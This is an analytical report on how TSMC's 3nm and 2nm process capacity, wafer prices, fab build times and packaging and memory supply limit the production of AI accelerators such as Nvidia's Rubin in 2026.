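# TSMC's 3nm and 2nm chip processes as a limit on the supply of AI chips

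## How N3 and N2 work, and which AI chips are made on them

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. In 2025 it made 12,682 products for 534 customers, according to its annual report. TSMC groups its manufacturing methods into generations, called process nodes. The two newest in volume production are N3 (the 3-nanometre family) and N2 (the 2-nanometre family). The numbers in these names don't measure any part of the chip.

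In N3's first years, TSMC used it mostly for phone and personal computer chips. In 2026 most of the leading AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, moved to N3 within months of each other, and TSMC says it cannot meet the demand. Because of how foundries make chips, these accelerators cannot simply move to another node, and a wafer ordered today does not add to this quarter's supply.

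### From a design to a finished accelerator

Nvidia designs Rubin, the accelerator it began selling in 2026, but owns no chip factory, so its engineers follow design rules that TSMC writes for one particular node, such as how thin a wire may be and how close together two transistors may sit. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the chairman, C.C. Wei, said that a customer needs two or three years to design a product that makes full use of an advanced process, and one or two more to bring it to volume production. The design stage ends with the tape-out, when the designer hands over the final layout and the foundry makes the masks, the patterned plates used to print the chip. If the N3 lines are full, the owner of a chip laid out for N3 can therefore move it to N5 (the previous family) or N2 only by laying it out again under different rules and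 paying for new masks.

Production starts with a wafer, a disc of pure silicon 300 millimetres across. The fab (chip factory) builds the circuit on it in layers. For each layer, it deposits a film, coats the film with a light-sensitive resist, projects a mask's pattern onto the resist, and etches away whatever the resist leaves exposed. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for older machines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV scanners. Older machines can also print very fine lines, but only if the fab splits a layer across several masks and aligns them. TSMC says EUV needs fewer masks and gives better control of variation. An advanced wafer goes through more than a thousand steps and spends three months or longer in the fab, so a wafer started in June becomes a finished accelerator in autumn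 at the earliest.

The wafer is then tested and cut into dies, which are rectangles of patterned silicon. A scanner can expose a field of only 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, so a die can be no larger than about 858 square millimetres, which is called the "reticle limit". AI chip designers make dies as large as this limit allows. NVIDIA describes its Rubin GPU as two reticle-limited dies in one package, with 336 billion transistors in total. A wafer has room for about sixty dies of that size.

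Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. Larger dies have lower yields because each is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, the yield is e^(−A·D), where A is the die's area and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. If D is 0.1 per square centimetre, a round number chosen for illustration, a phone processor of one square centimetre yields about 90 percent and an accelerator die of eight square centimetres about 45 percent. Accelerator makers reduce the loss by building in spare circuits and switching off faulty ones. Even so, the lower yield of large dies helps explain why phone chips usually come first on a new node and big AI dies follow once the defect rate has fallen.

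To become an accelerator, a working die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) close by. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips, which Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make on their own memory wafers, separate from the logic wafers used for processors. TSMC joins processor dies and HBM with an advanced packaging method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). The dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with far denser wiring than a circuit board. The interposer sits on a substrate that connects to the rest of the server.

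TSMC sells three versions of CoWoS. CoWoS-S has a silicon interposer, and CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with thin layers of redistribution wiring. CoWoS-L also uses redistribution wiring but embeds small pieces of silicon where the connections are densest, which makes larger packages practical. Before Rubin's launch, Notebookcheck reported that Nvidia would package it with CoWoS-L, at about four times the reticle area, compared with 3.3 times for its predecessor, Blackwell. Wei told analysts that TSMC had packages five times the reticle size in production by October 2026, according to a Chinese transcript of the call (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). Each Rubin GPU takes eight stacks of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, according to 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*.

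### The transistor in N3 and the transistor in N2

A transistor is a switch. Current runs from a source to a drain through a silicon channel, and the voltage on a third electrode, the gate, opens or closes that channel. Shrinking the transistor brings the drain closer to the source. The drain's electric field then reaches into the channel and weakens the barrier the gate has set up, so some current leaks through even when the switch is off. The leakage from one transistor is harmless, but three hundred billion leaking transistors waste a good deal of power as heat.

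N3 uses FinFETs, or fin field-effect transistors. The channel of a FinFET is a thin upright fin of silicon, and the gate wraps it on three sides. The gate controls the channel least at the base, where the fin joins the silicon underneath. N2 uses nanosheet, or "gate-all-around", transistors, in which the channel is a stack of horizontal silicon sheets, each completely surrounded by the gate. N2 is the first TSMC node to use this design (Shilov, 2022, *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node*).

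Below the voltage at which a transistor switches on, the current falls tenfold for every S millivolts that the gate voltage drops, so leakage in the off state is roughly proportional to 10^(−V/S), where V is the threshold voltage. At room temperature the physical minimum for S is about 60 millivolts, and S is higher when the gate controls its channel poorly. If the threshold is 300 millivolts and better control lowers S from 75 to 65 (again round figures, not TSMC's), leakage drops to about a quarter. The designer can keep that saving, or can lower the threshold and the supply voltage together until leakage is back where it was. The energy of each switching event rises with the square of the supply voltage, so lowering the voltage by a tenth saves almost a fifth of the switching energy.

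Nanosheets also give designers finer control over the trade-off between speed and power use, because designers can vary a nanosheet's width but can increase a FinFET's current only by adding whole fins. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep-dive details about its cutting edge 2nm process node* (2024) attributes most of N2's gains to the new transistor together with NanoFlex, TSMC's system for mixing different cell designs on one chip.

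TSMC compares N2 with N3E, the mainstream version of N3. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm class chips*, the company says N2 offers 10 to 15 percent more speed at the same power, or 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed. A chip cannot get both gains in full. TSMC also says N2 fits 15 percent more transistors into a given area for a chip that mixes logic, memory and analogue circuits, and up to 20 percent more for pure logic. These are the manufacturer's own figures for reference designs, and a particular chip may do better or worse.

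Transistor density matters most for wafer supply, and N2 improves it only slightly. N3E fit 1.3 times as many transistors into a mixed chip as N5 did, according to TSMC's 2022 comparison, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Reveals 2nm Node*. An N2 wafer holds only about 15 percent more transistors than an N3E wafer. N2 saves a lot of electricity, which is valuable in a data centre, but does little to increase the number of chips from each wafer.

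### The versions of each node

"N3" covers several processes, and what is true of one may not be true of another. TSMC began volume production of the first in late 2022 and had its first revenue from it in 2023. The company called it N3, but analysts call it N3B to distinguish it from the others. According to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, N3B had yield problems and cost too much for the density it offered.

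TSMC made N3E cheaper per wafer and easier to manufacture than the original N3 by relaxing the design and removing many of the EUV layers. Each EUV layer requires another pass through an extremely expensive scanner, along with its own coating, etching and inspection, and adds another chance of a defect. N3E was also faster in TSMC's 2022 comparison, which put it 18 percent ahead of N5 in speed at equal power, compared with 10 to 15 percent for the original N3. N3E was the first version to be widely adopted, and later versions are based on it.

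| Process | Volume production | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| N3 (N3B) | 2022 | First version; FinFET transistors, many EUV layers |
| N3E | 2023 | Relaxed design with far fewer EUV layers |
| N3P | 2024 | Optical shrink of N3E: faster, denser, same design rules |
| N3X | 2025 | 5 percent faster than N3P in the same area, with somewhat more leakage |
| N3C | Expected in 2026 | Compact cells and a simpler, cheaper process, based on N3P |
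| N2 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | First nanosheet process |
| N2P | Planned for the second half of 2026 | 5 percent faster than N2, same design rules |
| A16 | Planned for the second half of 2026 | Nanosheets with the power wiring on the back of the wafer; 8 to 10 percent faster than N2P |

The dates come from TSMC's annual report and its January 2026 call, and most of the comparisons come from TSMC's technology pages. N2 production started at two sites in Taiwan, Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. By the third quarter of 2026, N2 accounted for 8 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue and N3 for 33 percent.

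N3E and N3P share design rules, as do N2 and N2P, so customers can move a chip from the first version to the second with modest effort. Moving a chip between versions of N3 doesn't free any N3 capacity, however, because the chip still needs an N3 wafer.

### Which AI chips use which node

Chip designers publish transistor counts and speeds more readily than they name their process. Nvidia says Blackwell uses 4NP, a custom version of TSMC's 4-nanometre technology, which belongs to the N5 family. Its page on the Vera Rubin platform, which combines the Rubin GPU with the Vera processor, doesn't name a process. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* says the GPU is made on TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Chiam and colleagues specify N3P, though in one place they write "3NP", which looks like Nvidia's name for a custom variant.

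The transistor counts support a move of about that size. Blackwell has 208 billion transistors on two reticle-limited dies, and Rubin has 336 billion, also on two. That is 1.6 times as many, the same ratio TSMC gives for the logic density of N3E over N5. The match is loose, because 4NP is somewhat denser than N5 and no accelerator consists of logic alone. Still, it shows what designers gain from a new node when they can't make the dies any larger.

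Chiam and colleagues are the table's only source for the nodes of Google's, Amazon's, AMD's and Meta's chips. SemiAnalysis follows these supply chains closely and sells its models of them to investors, but its roadmap dates from March 2026, and the plans in it may have been delayed since. Microsoft itself said its Maia 200 was a 3-nanometre TSMC chip when it announced the accelerator in January 2026. The evidence is weakest for the accelerator that OpenAI is developing with the chip company Broadcom. Reuters reported in February 2025 that TSMC would make it on a 3-nanometre process, and the companies later said they would begin installing it in the second half of 2026.

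| Chip | Maker | TSMC node | Status by December 2026 | Source for the node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | Nvidia | 4NP | In full production | Maker |
| Rubin | Nvidia | N3P | In full production, more than 1,000 racks a month | Analysts and press |
| TPU v7 | Google | N3E | In production since 2025, with a large increase in 2026 | Analysts |
| TPU v8 | Google | N3 family | Start of the changeover from v7 expected in 2026 | Analysts |
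| Trainium3 | Amazon | N3P | First volume wafers in early 2026, large output expected in the second half | Analysts |
| MI350 | AMD | N3 family | In production | Analysts |
| MI400 | AMD | N2 for compute dies, N3 for other dies | AMD's target was the second half of 2026 | Analysts |
| MTIA | Meta | N3 family | Moving to N3, at much lower volumes than the others | Analysts |
| Maia 200 | Microsoft | N3 family | Announced in January 2026 | Maker |
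| Chip with Broadcom | OpenAI | N3 family | First installations planned for the second half of 2026 | Press |

AMD's MI400 is the only product in the table that uses N2. Its compute dies are made on N2 and its supporting dies on N3, so AMD needs an allocation of both kinds of wafer to make the chip. N3 is therefore the most important node for AI in 2026, while N2 is still used mostly for phones.

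Much of the AI computing power that customers received during the year did not come from N3 either. Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin throughout 2026 because its supply chain was more mature. Nvidia's November results fit that forecast: Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion of the company's $115.8 billion revenue in its first quarter on sale (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). But the changeover was moving fast by then. On 1 December, Nvidia vice-president Ian Buck said the company was shipping over 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, which 박 converts into 72,000 GPUs. Each GPU has two compute dies, so Nvidia alone was using 144,000 dies a month, each as large as a scanner can print.

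### The other N3 chips in an AI server

AI data centres use N3 for other chips as well as accelerators. Nvidia's standard Vera Rubin rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, the general-purpose processors that send work to the GPUs. Chiam and colleagues report that the Vera CPU is made entirely on N3P. At 1,000 racks a month, Nvidia would need 36,000 of these CPUs in addition to the accelerator dies. When NVIDIA (2026) presented the platform in January, it also listed four other chips, all for networking and data handling.

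According to SemiAnalysis, at least two of these also use N3: the NVLink 6 switch, which links the GPUs inside a rack so that they can work as a single machine, and Spectrum-6, an Ethernet switch that carries traffic between racks. Broadcom's competing Ethernet switch, Tomahawk 6, also uses N3.

Data travels between racks as light through glass fibre. At each end of a fibre, a small chip called an optical digital signal processor cleans up the electrical signal on its way into or out of the optics. Rubin gives every GPU 1.6 terabits per second of bandwidth to the network outside the rack, split into eight lanes of 200 gigabits per second, and Chiam and colleagues expect these processors to start moving to 3 nanometres at that speed.

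The CPU share may well grow. AI agents carry out long tasks by running programs and calling on other software, and much of that work runs on CPUs. Nvidia now offers a rack built around 256 Vera CPUs for this kind of work. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July 2026, Wei said that CPUs were resurging in AI data centres, adding to the demand for silicon from accelerators, and that almost all the companies designing such CPUs were already TSMC customers.

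## Wafer capacity, prices and why expansion is slow

### Estimates of monthly capacity

TSMC reports each quarter what share of its wafer revenue came from each node, but not how many N3 or N2 wafers it can make. Its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 gives wafer shipments only as a total for all nodes, which was 3.96 million with smaller wafers converted to their 300-millimetre equivalent. The monthly capacity figures for N3 and N2 come from journalists and analysts.

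The most detailed set of estimates in the table comes from 정 (September 2026), *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대*. The others come from two TechNode articles, *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (June 2026) and *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (August 2026).

| Node | Period | Wafers per month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 | End of 2025 | 120,000–130,000 | 정 |
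| N3 | Second quarter of 2026 | 160,000–175,000 | TechNode |
| N3 | End of 2026 (forecast) | 180,000 | 정 |
| N3 | Mid-2027 (forecast) | 210,000 | 정 |
| N2 | End of 2026 (forecast) | 90,000 | 정 |
| N2 | Next milestone, as of August 2026 | 100,000 | TechNode |
| N2 | Mid-2027 (forecast) | 110,000 | 정 |

A steady climb between the first two N3 figures would put capacity at roughly 150,000 wafers a month early in 2026.

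Taiwan's United Daily News reported that TSMC had shared its expansion plans for 2027 with suppliers. Suppliers need such plans to schedule their own production, so they are well placed to know them. But the forecasts are second-hand accounts of a plan, and several press estimates may come from the same few companies. If so, the agreement between those estimates is weaker evidence than it seems.

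### N3 and N2 in TSMC's revenue

The revenue shares are more reliable because TSMC publishes them. The 2025 shares are in its management report, and SemiWiki (2026) reprinted the release for the first quarter of 2026. TSMC gave the second-quarter shares on its July call, and 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reported the third-quarter shares. The dollar figures for 2025 are calculated from the growth rates in the 2026 results.

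| Quarter | TSMC revenue | N5 share of wafer revenue | N3 share | N2 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3Q25 | $33.1 billion | 37% | 23% | none |
| 4Q25 | $33.7 billion | 35% | 28% | none |
| 1Q26 | $35.9 billion | 36% | 25% | none |
| 2Q26 | $40.2 billion | 33% | 30% | 3% |
| 3Q26 | $46.7 billion | 28% | 33% | 8% |

N3 accounts for a larger share of TSMC's wafer revenue than of its wafer shipments. It brought in 28 percent of wafer revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025. If TSMC was making about 125,000 N3 wafers a month at the end of that year, they were roughly a tenth of the wafers it shipped that quarter. N2 did not appear in the revenue figures until two quarters after its volume production began.

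### Checking the capacity estimates against revenue

Revenue offers a way to test the capacity estimates. Let R be TSMC's revenue in a quarter, w the fraction of it that comes from wafers, s the node's share of wafer revenue and N the number of wafers sold. The average price of a wafer is then

P = R × w × s / N

Someone who trusts a price estimate more than a capacity estimate can solve for N instead, as the research institute Epoch AI has done.

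In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC's revenue was $46.7 billion, and N3 accounted for 33 percent of wafer revenue. If all the revenue had come from wafers, N3 would have brought in $15.4 billion. But TSMC also charges for packaging, testing and masks. Advanced packaging made up slightly over 10 percent of revenue in 2025, and TSMC expected a share in the low teens for 2026, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the January call. Subtracting 13 percent leaves $13.4 billion for N3. Three months at 180,000 wafers a month is 540,000 wafers, which gives an average price of about $24,800 per wafer.

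That average price is probably too low, because 540,000 wafers is probably too many. 정's figure of 180,000 a month is for the end of the year, and most of the N3 wafers that TSMC sold in the third quarter must have started production in the second, given the time a wafer spends in the fab. TechNode's figure of 160,000 to 175,000 a month gives 480,000 to 525,000 wafers over three months, which raises the average price to between $25,500 and $27,900.

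Published prices are lower. TSMC keeps its contracts confidential, and the most quoted figure for N3, about $20,000 a wafer, comes from a 2022 report in the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes. For that price to hold in the third quarter of 2026, TSMC would have had to sell about 670,000 N3 wafers, or 224,000 a month, which is more than 정 expects it to be able to make in mid-2027. The published price is therefore the input most likely to be wrong, and it may be outdated because it is four years old.

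The calculation also raises doubts about the capacity estimates. Matching each quarter's revenue with the previous quarter's capacity gives an average N3 price of about $20,800 in the first quarter of 2026, $23,300 in the second and $26,700 in the third, based on capacities of 125,000, 150,000 and 167,500 wafers a month. That would be a rise of 28 percent in half a year, nearly twice the increase that TechNode reported for the second half of 2026. Perhaps the estimate for the end of 2025 included machines that were not yet producing wafers for sale. Or TSMC may have sold more N3 wafers in the third quarter than the estimates allow for, since it has been using capacity from older nodes for N3. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the revenue figures, so any single quarter's wafer count could easily be off by 10 or 15 percent.

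The Taiwanese press has quoted a price of about $30,000 per N2 wafer since 2024. N2's 8 percent share came to about $3.3 billion in the third quarter, again after taking off 13 percent. At $30,000 each, that is about 108,000 wafers, or 36,000 a month, well under half of the 90,000 to 100,000 in the capacity forecasts. Most of the difference is probably because the wafers sold in the third quarter were started months earlier, when N2 had far fewer machines running.

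A reasonable estimate for the price of an N3 wafer in late 2026 is therefore about $25,000 to $28,000. The $30,000 figure for an N2 wafer comes only from press reports and may be out of date, as the old N3 price was. If both are roughly right, an N2 wafer costs 7 to 20 percent more than an N3 wafer and holds about 15 percent more transistors, so moving to N2 does little to lower the cost per transistor.

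### Price rises

TechNode reported in June that N3 prices might rise 15 percent in the second half of 2026. On TSMC's July call, JPMorgan analyst Gokul Hariharan asked whether TSMC felt freer to charge more now that memory makers had become more profitable than it was. C.C. Wei answered that he was "really jealous" of a memory company's 86 percent gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs), but that he did not want to squeeze customers out of the market. He said TSMC would not suddenly multiply its prices by four or five, but wanted a margin high enough to pay for its long-term expansion.

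Wei's answer is consistent with a price rise of 15 percent, and so are TSMC's margins, though they don't prove it. In July the chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, expected the start-up costs of N2 to take 3 to 4 percentage points off the gross margin in the second half of the year. The margin fell by only 1.3 points in the third quarter, from 67.7 to 66.4 percent, so something offset about two points of the expected fall. N3 accounted for about a quarter of total revenue, and raising its price by 15 percent with no change in costs would add a little over one point to the margin. Higher productivity could have had the same effect, and Huang had said he was counting partly on cost improvements.

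Even if the whole increase went through, it would be small compared with the shortage. Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said on the July call that analysts assumed demand for 3-nanometre and newer chips was 30 to 50 percent above what TSMC could supply. Wei called the gap "very big" but gave no number. TSMC rations its wafers instead of raising the price until demand falls to meet supply. Wei said it was working with customers to allocate wafers so that CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators stayed in balance. A chip designer willing to pay more may therefore still not get more wafers, and the wafer price is a poor guide to how scarce N3 is.

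### Why a new fab takes years

On TSMC's January 2026 call with analysts, Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build, and that the company's 2026 spending would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027. Building a fab involves four overlapping stages.

1. **Cleanroom.** Builders put up the shell and, inside it, a hall with filtered air, steady temperature and very little vibration. The site also needs its own plant for ultrapure water, gases and chemicals, and a large power supply.
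2. **Tool installation.** Machines that TSMC ordered long before arrive in parts. Technicians assemble them, connect them to power, gas and water, and calibrate them. EUV scanners are among the slowest to set up.
3. **Qualification.** Engineers run test wafers through each machine and then through the whole process, and compare the dies with those from an existing fab. A fault that shows up only in the finished dies can cost a season. Customers also test chips from the new line before they accept them for sale.
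4. **Ramp.** TSMC starts more wafers each month as further machines come into use and yields settle.

TSMC's second fab in Arizona shows roughly how long the later stages take. According to 张's transcript of the October call, Wei said that construction was complete and that TSMC was moving in and installing tools. He expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, more than eight months later.

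Introducing a new process takes even longer. Wei said in July that developing one, preparing the capacity and reaching high-volume production now takes more than five years, and five to seven years for A14, the node planned to follow N2 and A16.

Some of the delay comes before construction starts. TSMC has to decide on a fab years before it can know the demand, and it doesn't take customers' forecasts at face value. Wei said he believed every customer was telling him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because each company plans aggressively and their forecasts add up to too much. Building too many fabs would be expensive. TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Three Months Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) show depreciation, the yearly write-down of buildings and machines, of NT$163 billion for the quarter. That equalled 14 percent of revenue when the advanced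 lines were busy, and most of it would remain if they stood idle.

### How TSMC is adding wafers

TSMC usually stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target. Wei said in October that N3 was an exception because demand would stay high for years. In July he had described three additional N3 fabs, one each in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. By October there was a fourth, also in Taiwan.

| New N3 fab | Volume production | Status in October 2026 |
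|---|---|---|
| Tainan | First half of 2027 | On schedule |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 | Building complete, tools going in; slightly ahead of plan |
| Tainan, additional fab | First half of 2028 | Newly announced |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 | Progressing well, according to Wei |

Until the first of these opens, extra N3 wafers have to come from existing buildings. TSMC is converting N5 machines in Taiwan to N3, raising the output of its existing machines, and shifting work between N7, N5 and N3 lines. Wei gave no wafer numbers for these measures.

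Converting N5 lines reduces the capacity available for AI chips, because Nvidia's Blackwell belongs to the N5 family and was still selling in large volumes in 2026. The revenue figures show little effect so far. N5's share fell from 37 to 28 percent in a year, but total revenue grew so fast that N5 sales rose from about $12.2 billion a quarter to $13.1 billion, before subtracting packaging and other non-wafer revenue. N5 sales fell slightly between the second and third quarters of 2026.

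N2 capacity is growing faster than N3 capacity. A chart at TSMC's 2026 technology symposium showed capacity for the N2 family, which includes A16, growing by about 70 percent a year from 2026 to 2028, nearly tripling in two years. The same chart showed combined N3 and N5 capacity growing by 25 percent a year from 2022 to 2027. When Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs asked in July whether those rates still held, Wei replied, "now is bigger". In October he said the N2 family's annual capacity would more than double in 2027.

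Wei's promised doubling refers to the capacity of a whole year, so it can be consistent with 정's figures, in which monthly N2 capacity grows by only 22 percent between the end of 2026 and the middle of 2027. If N2 capacity climbed evenly during 2026 from 10,000 wafers a month (an invented starting point) to 90,000, it would average 50,000 for the year. An average of 110,000 in 2027 would more than double the annual total, even though most of the increase in monthly capacity had happened by December 2026. Forecasts that apply Wei's doubling to the monthly rate at the end of 2026 will therefore be much too high.

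TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion in July. Advanced processes get 70 to 80 percent of it, and packaging, testing, mask making and other items share 10 to 20 percent. Wei attributed the increase mainly to growing demand and partly to inflation in tool prices, so some of the extra money buys the same machines at higher prices. On 15 October TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44 percent but left the capital budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026)).

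TSMC spent about $11.1 billion of that budget in the first quarter, $15.7 billion in the second and $13.8 billion in the third. It would have to spend more than $19 billion in the fourth to reach even the bottom of the range. Payments can lag behind deliveries by months, so the spending figures alone don't show whether tools were arriving late.

TSMC's description of the tool market changed between July and October. In July, Huang said the company did not foresee "any bottlenecks" to its expansion plans because it worked with tool makers well in advance. In October he again mentioned this early planning but said that tool supply was now tight, according to both the English summary in AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026) and 张's Chinese transcript. ASML, whose EUV output limits the whole industry in the longer run, said its planned capacity would leave some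 demand unmet in 2027 and 2028, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Keeps 2026 Spending Plan at Up to $64 Billion* (2026).

TSMC is also looking for sites and partners beyond its current plans. In July it announced another $100 billion for Arizona to build packaging plants and fabs for N2 and newer nodes, but gave no schedule. It has since sent a team to assess Texas. It is also discussing using capacity at Terafab, the chip factory project of Elon Musk's companies, on the condition that TSMC runs any plant involved.

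Little of this will help in 2027. TSMC expects supply to be even tighter that year than in 2026, according to a report on its October call (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). Wei was less definite. According to 郑, he said that customers were still raising their demand while TSMC expanded, and that he could not judge whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow.

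## Whether logic wafers are what limits AI chip output

A shortage of N3 wafers limits the number of AI chips only if nothing else runs out first. Each accelerator also needs capacity on a CoWoS line, several stacks of HBM and, before anyone can use it, a data centre with electricity to spare. The number of accelerators that companies can put to work is the smallest of four amounts:

accelerators = min(L/l, C/c, H/h, P/p)

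Each accelerator needs logic wafers, CoWoS wafers, HBM and powered data-centre space, so output is limited by whichever runs out first. Suppose there are enough logic wafers for 10 million accelerators, enough CoWoS for 9 million, enough HBM for 8 million and enough power for 12 million (all invented figures). Output is then 8 million, and extra logic wafers would not raise it. A fifth more HBM would be enough for 9.6 million accelerators, but output would rise only to 9 million because CoWoS would then run out.

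L counts only the wafers that AI companies can get, which may be far fewer than TSMC makes. Unlike a shortage of the other inputs, a shortage of power reduces chip production only later, when buyers cut their orders, because a company can store finished accelerators while it waits for a building with power.

### What AI chips used in 2025

Epoch AI estimated that accelerators designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and of its HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12 percent of the logic wafers made on 3- to 5-nanometre processes. It concluded that CoWoS and HBM were the main bottlenecks that year.

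Epoch AI estimated the total supply of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated wafer price. It then scaled the result up to the whole world by assuming that TSMC has about 90 percent of advanced capacity. For CoWoS, it drew a straight line between press estimates of monthly capacity at the end of each year. For HBM, it used the value of the market, which the memory maker Micron put at $35 billion for 2025.

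On the demand side, Epoch AI began with the number of accelerators each company sold, which it had estimated from revenue and average prices. It added chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold, and converted the total into inputs. For logic, the conversion is

wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Packaging yield comes into the formula because a failed package ruins the dies already attached to it.

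Chip sales also have to be compared with supply from an earlier period, because a chip sold in June used its wafer and packaging months before, when supply was smaller. Epoch AI first assumed a lag of 16 weeks for logic and 8 weeks for CoWoS and HBM. It later began counting logic wafers when TSMC finishes them, which shortened the logic lag to 10 weeks.

| Input | Four designers' share in 2025, first estimate | Revised estimate |
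|---|---|---|
| HBM, by value | Over 90% | About 90% |
| CoWoS | Over 90% | About 87% |
| 3–5nm logic wafers | About 12% | About 10% |

The number of logic wafers hardly changed between the two versions. It was 12 percent of an estimated supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers in the first and 10 percent of about 3.8 million in the second, or roughly 400,000 in both.

Almost every input to the model is uncertain, including prices, yields and chip sales. Epoch AI ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing each input at random from a plausible range, and reported the median with a 90 percent interval. It trusts the annual totals more than the quarterly ones, which depend heavily on the assumed lags and on when companies built up their inventories. It left out other accelerator designers, such as Meta, Microsoft and Huawei.

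TSMC's figures suggest the estimate of AI's logic share may be too low. In January 2026 TSMC said AI accelerators had brought in a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue, or about $21 billion to $23 billion. Epoch AI's estimates of what the four designers spent on logic and CoWoS total only $15.3 billion. TSMC's figure isn't limited to those four, which probably explains part of the difference. Even if the whole difference had been spent on logic wafers, AI's share would have been only about a fifth.

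A high share doesn't prove a shortage, though. Accelerators are almost the only products that use CoWoS and HBM, so their makers would buy most of the supply even in a glut. The CoWoS figures are stronger evidence than the HBM figures, because Epoch AI compared CoWoS demand with capacity rather than with sales. The four designers used 99 percent of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025, but only 83 to 86 percent in each later quarter, after TSMC expanded it. Their share of HBM reached 97 percent in the fourth quarter, and SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year. HBM was therefore probably the tightest input by the end of 2025.

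### How a small share of logic becomes a shortage

In 2025, AI companies could get more logic wafers without taking many from other customers. AI used 10 percent of the total, so doubling its wafers would have taken 11 percent of other customers' supply. But if AI uses 60 percent of a node, doubling is impossible without new capacity, even if every other customer leaves.

Most of the wafers that AI doesn't use carry chips for phones, PCs and other products, so they aren't spare. The makers of those products planned the chips years ahead for a particular node. Epoch AI thought Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers in 2025 than the four accelerator designers combined. Because a chip is tied to its node, a designer can face a shortage on N3 even when the combined total of wafers looks ample.

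TSMC was slow to prepare for this. According to *TSMC Risk*, a January 2026 Stratechery essay, TSMC's capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, even though ChatGPT had set off a surge of AI investment at the end of 2022. Fabs take years to build, so the lower spending affected customers at about the time the accelerators moved to N3.

Chiam and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that they thought logic wafers had replaced CoWoS packaging as the main bottleneck. They estimated that AI would take just under 60 percent of N3 output that year and 86 percent in 2027. They expected TSMC to run N3 at more than 100 percent of its rated capacity in the second half of 2026 by speeding up existing lines and moving some steps to other fabs.

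Epoch AI's 12 percent and SemiAnalysis's 60 percent don't conflict, because they measure different things. Epoch AI's figure is for 2025, when most accelerators still used the N5 family, and it counts only four companies' accelerators as a share of N3 and N5 wafers together. SemiAnalysis's figure is for N3 alone in 2026, and it includes the CPUs and networking chips in AI servers. If TSMC makes about 1.8 million N3 wafers in 2026, in line with the capacity estimates, AI would use almost 1.1 million of them. That is about a quarter of N3 and N5 output combined, before counting any Blackwell chips on N5. On these figures, AI's share of advanced logic more than doubles in a year, but much of the gap between 12 and 60 percent comes from the different definitions.

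The 2027 figure is less certain because it looks further ahead. If N3 output grows by about 40 percent in 2027, an AI share of 86 percent would leave other customers with about half as many N3 wafers as in 2026. Some of them would not need the lost wafers, because phone makers were already planning to move their best chips to N2. Chiam and colleagues think the shortage is speeding up that move.

A shortage of N3 wafers also can't limit total accelerator output by itself, because Nvidia could make more Blackwells on N5. It limits the total only if N5 wafers are also scarce or the older chips are a poor substitute. TSMC's conversion of N5 machines to N3 links the two shortages, because it adds N3 capacity by reducing N5 capacity.

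### Packaging

Chen (2026) reported in September, in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, that CoWoS packaging was still in short supply, as was 3nm and 2nm capacity, and that Nvidia and Apple had the largest allocations.

Press estimates collected by Epoch AI put CoWoS capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 a year later, an increase of about 43 percent. But Rubin packages are larger than Blackwell packages, and at the reported sizes a CoWoS wafer holds roughly a sixth fewer of them. After a complete switch from Blackwell to Rubin, 43 percent more wafers would therefore yield only about 18 percent more packages.

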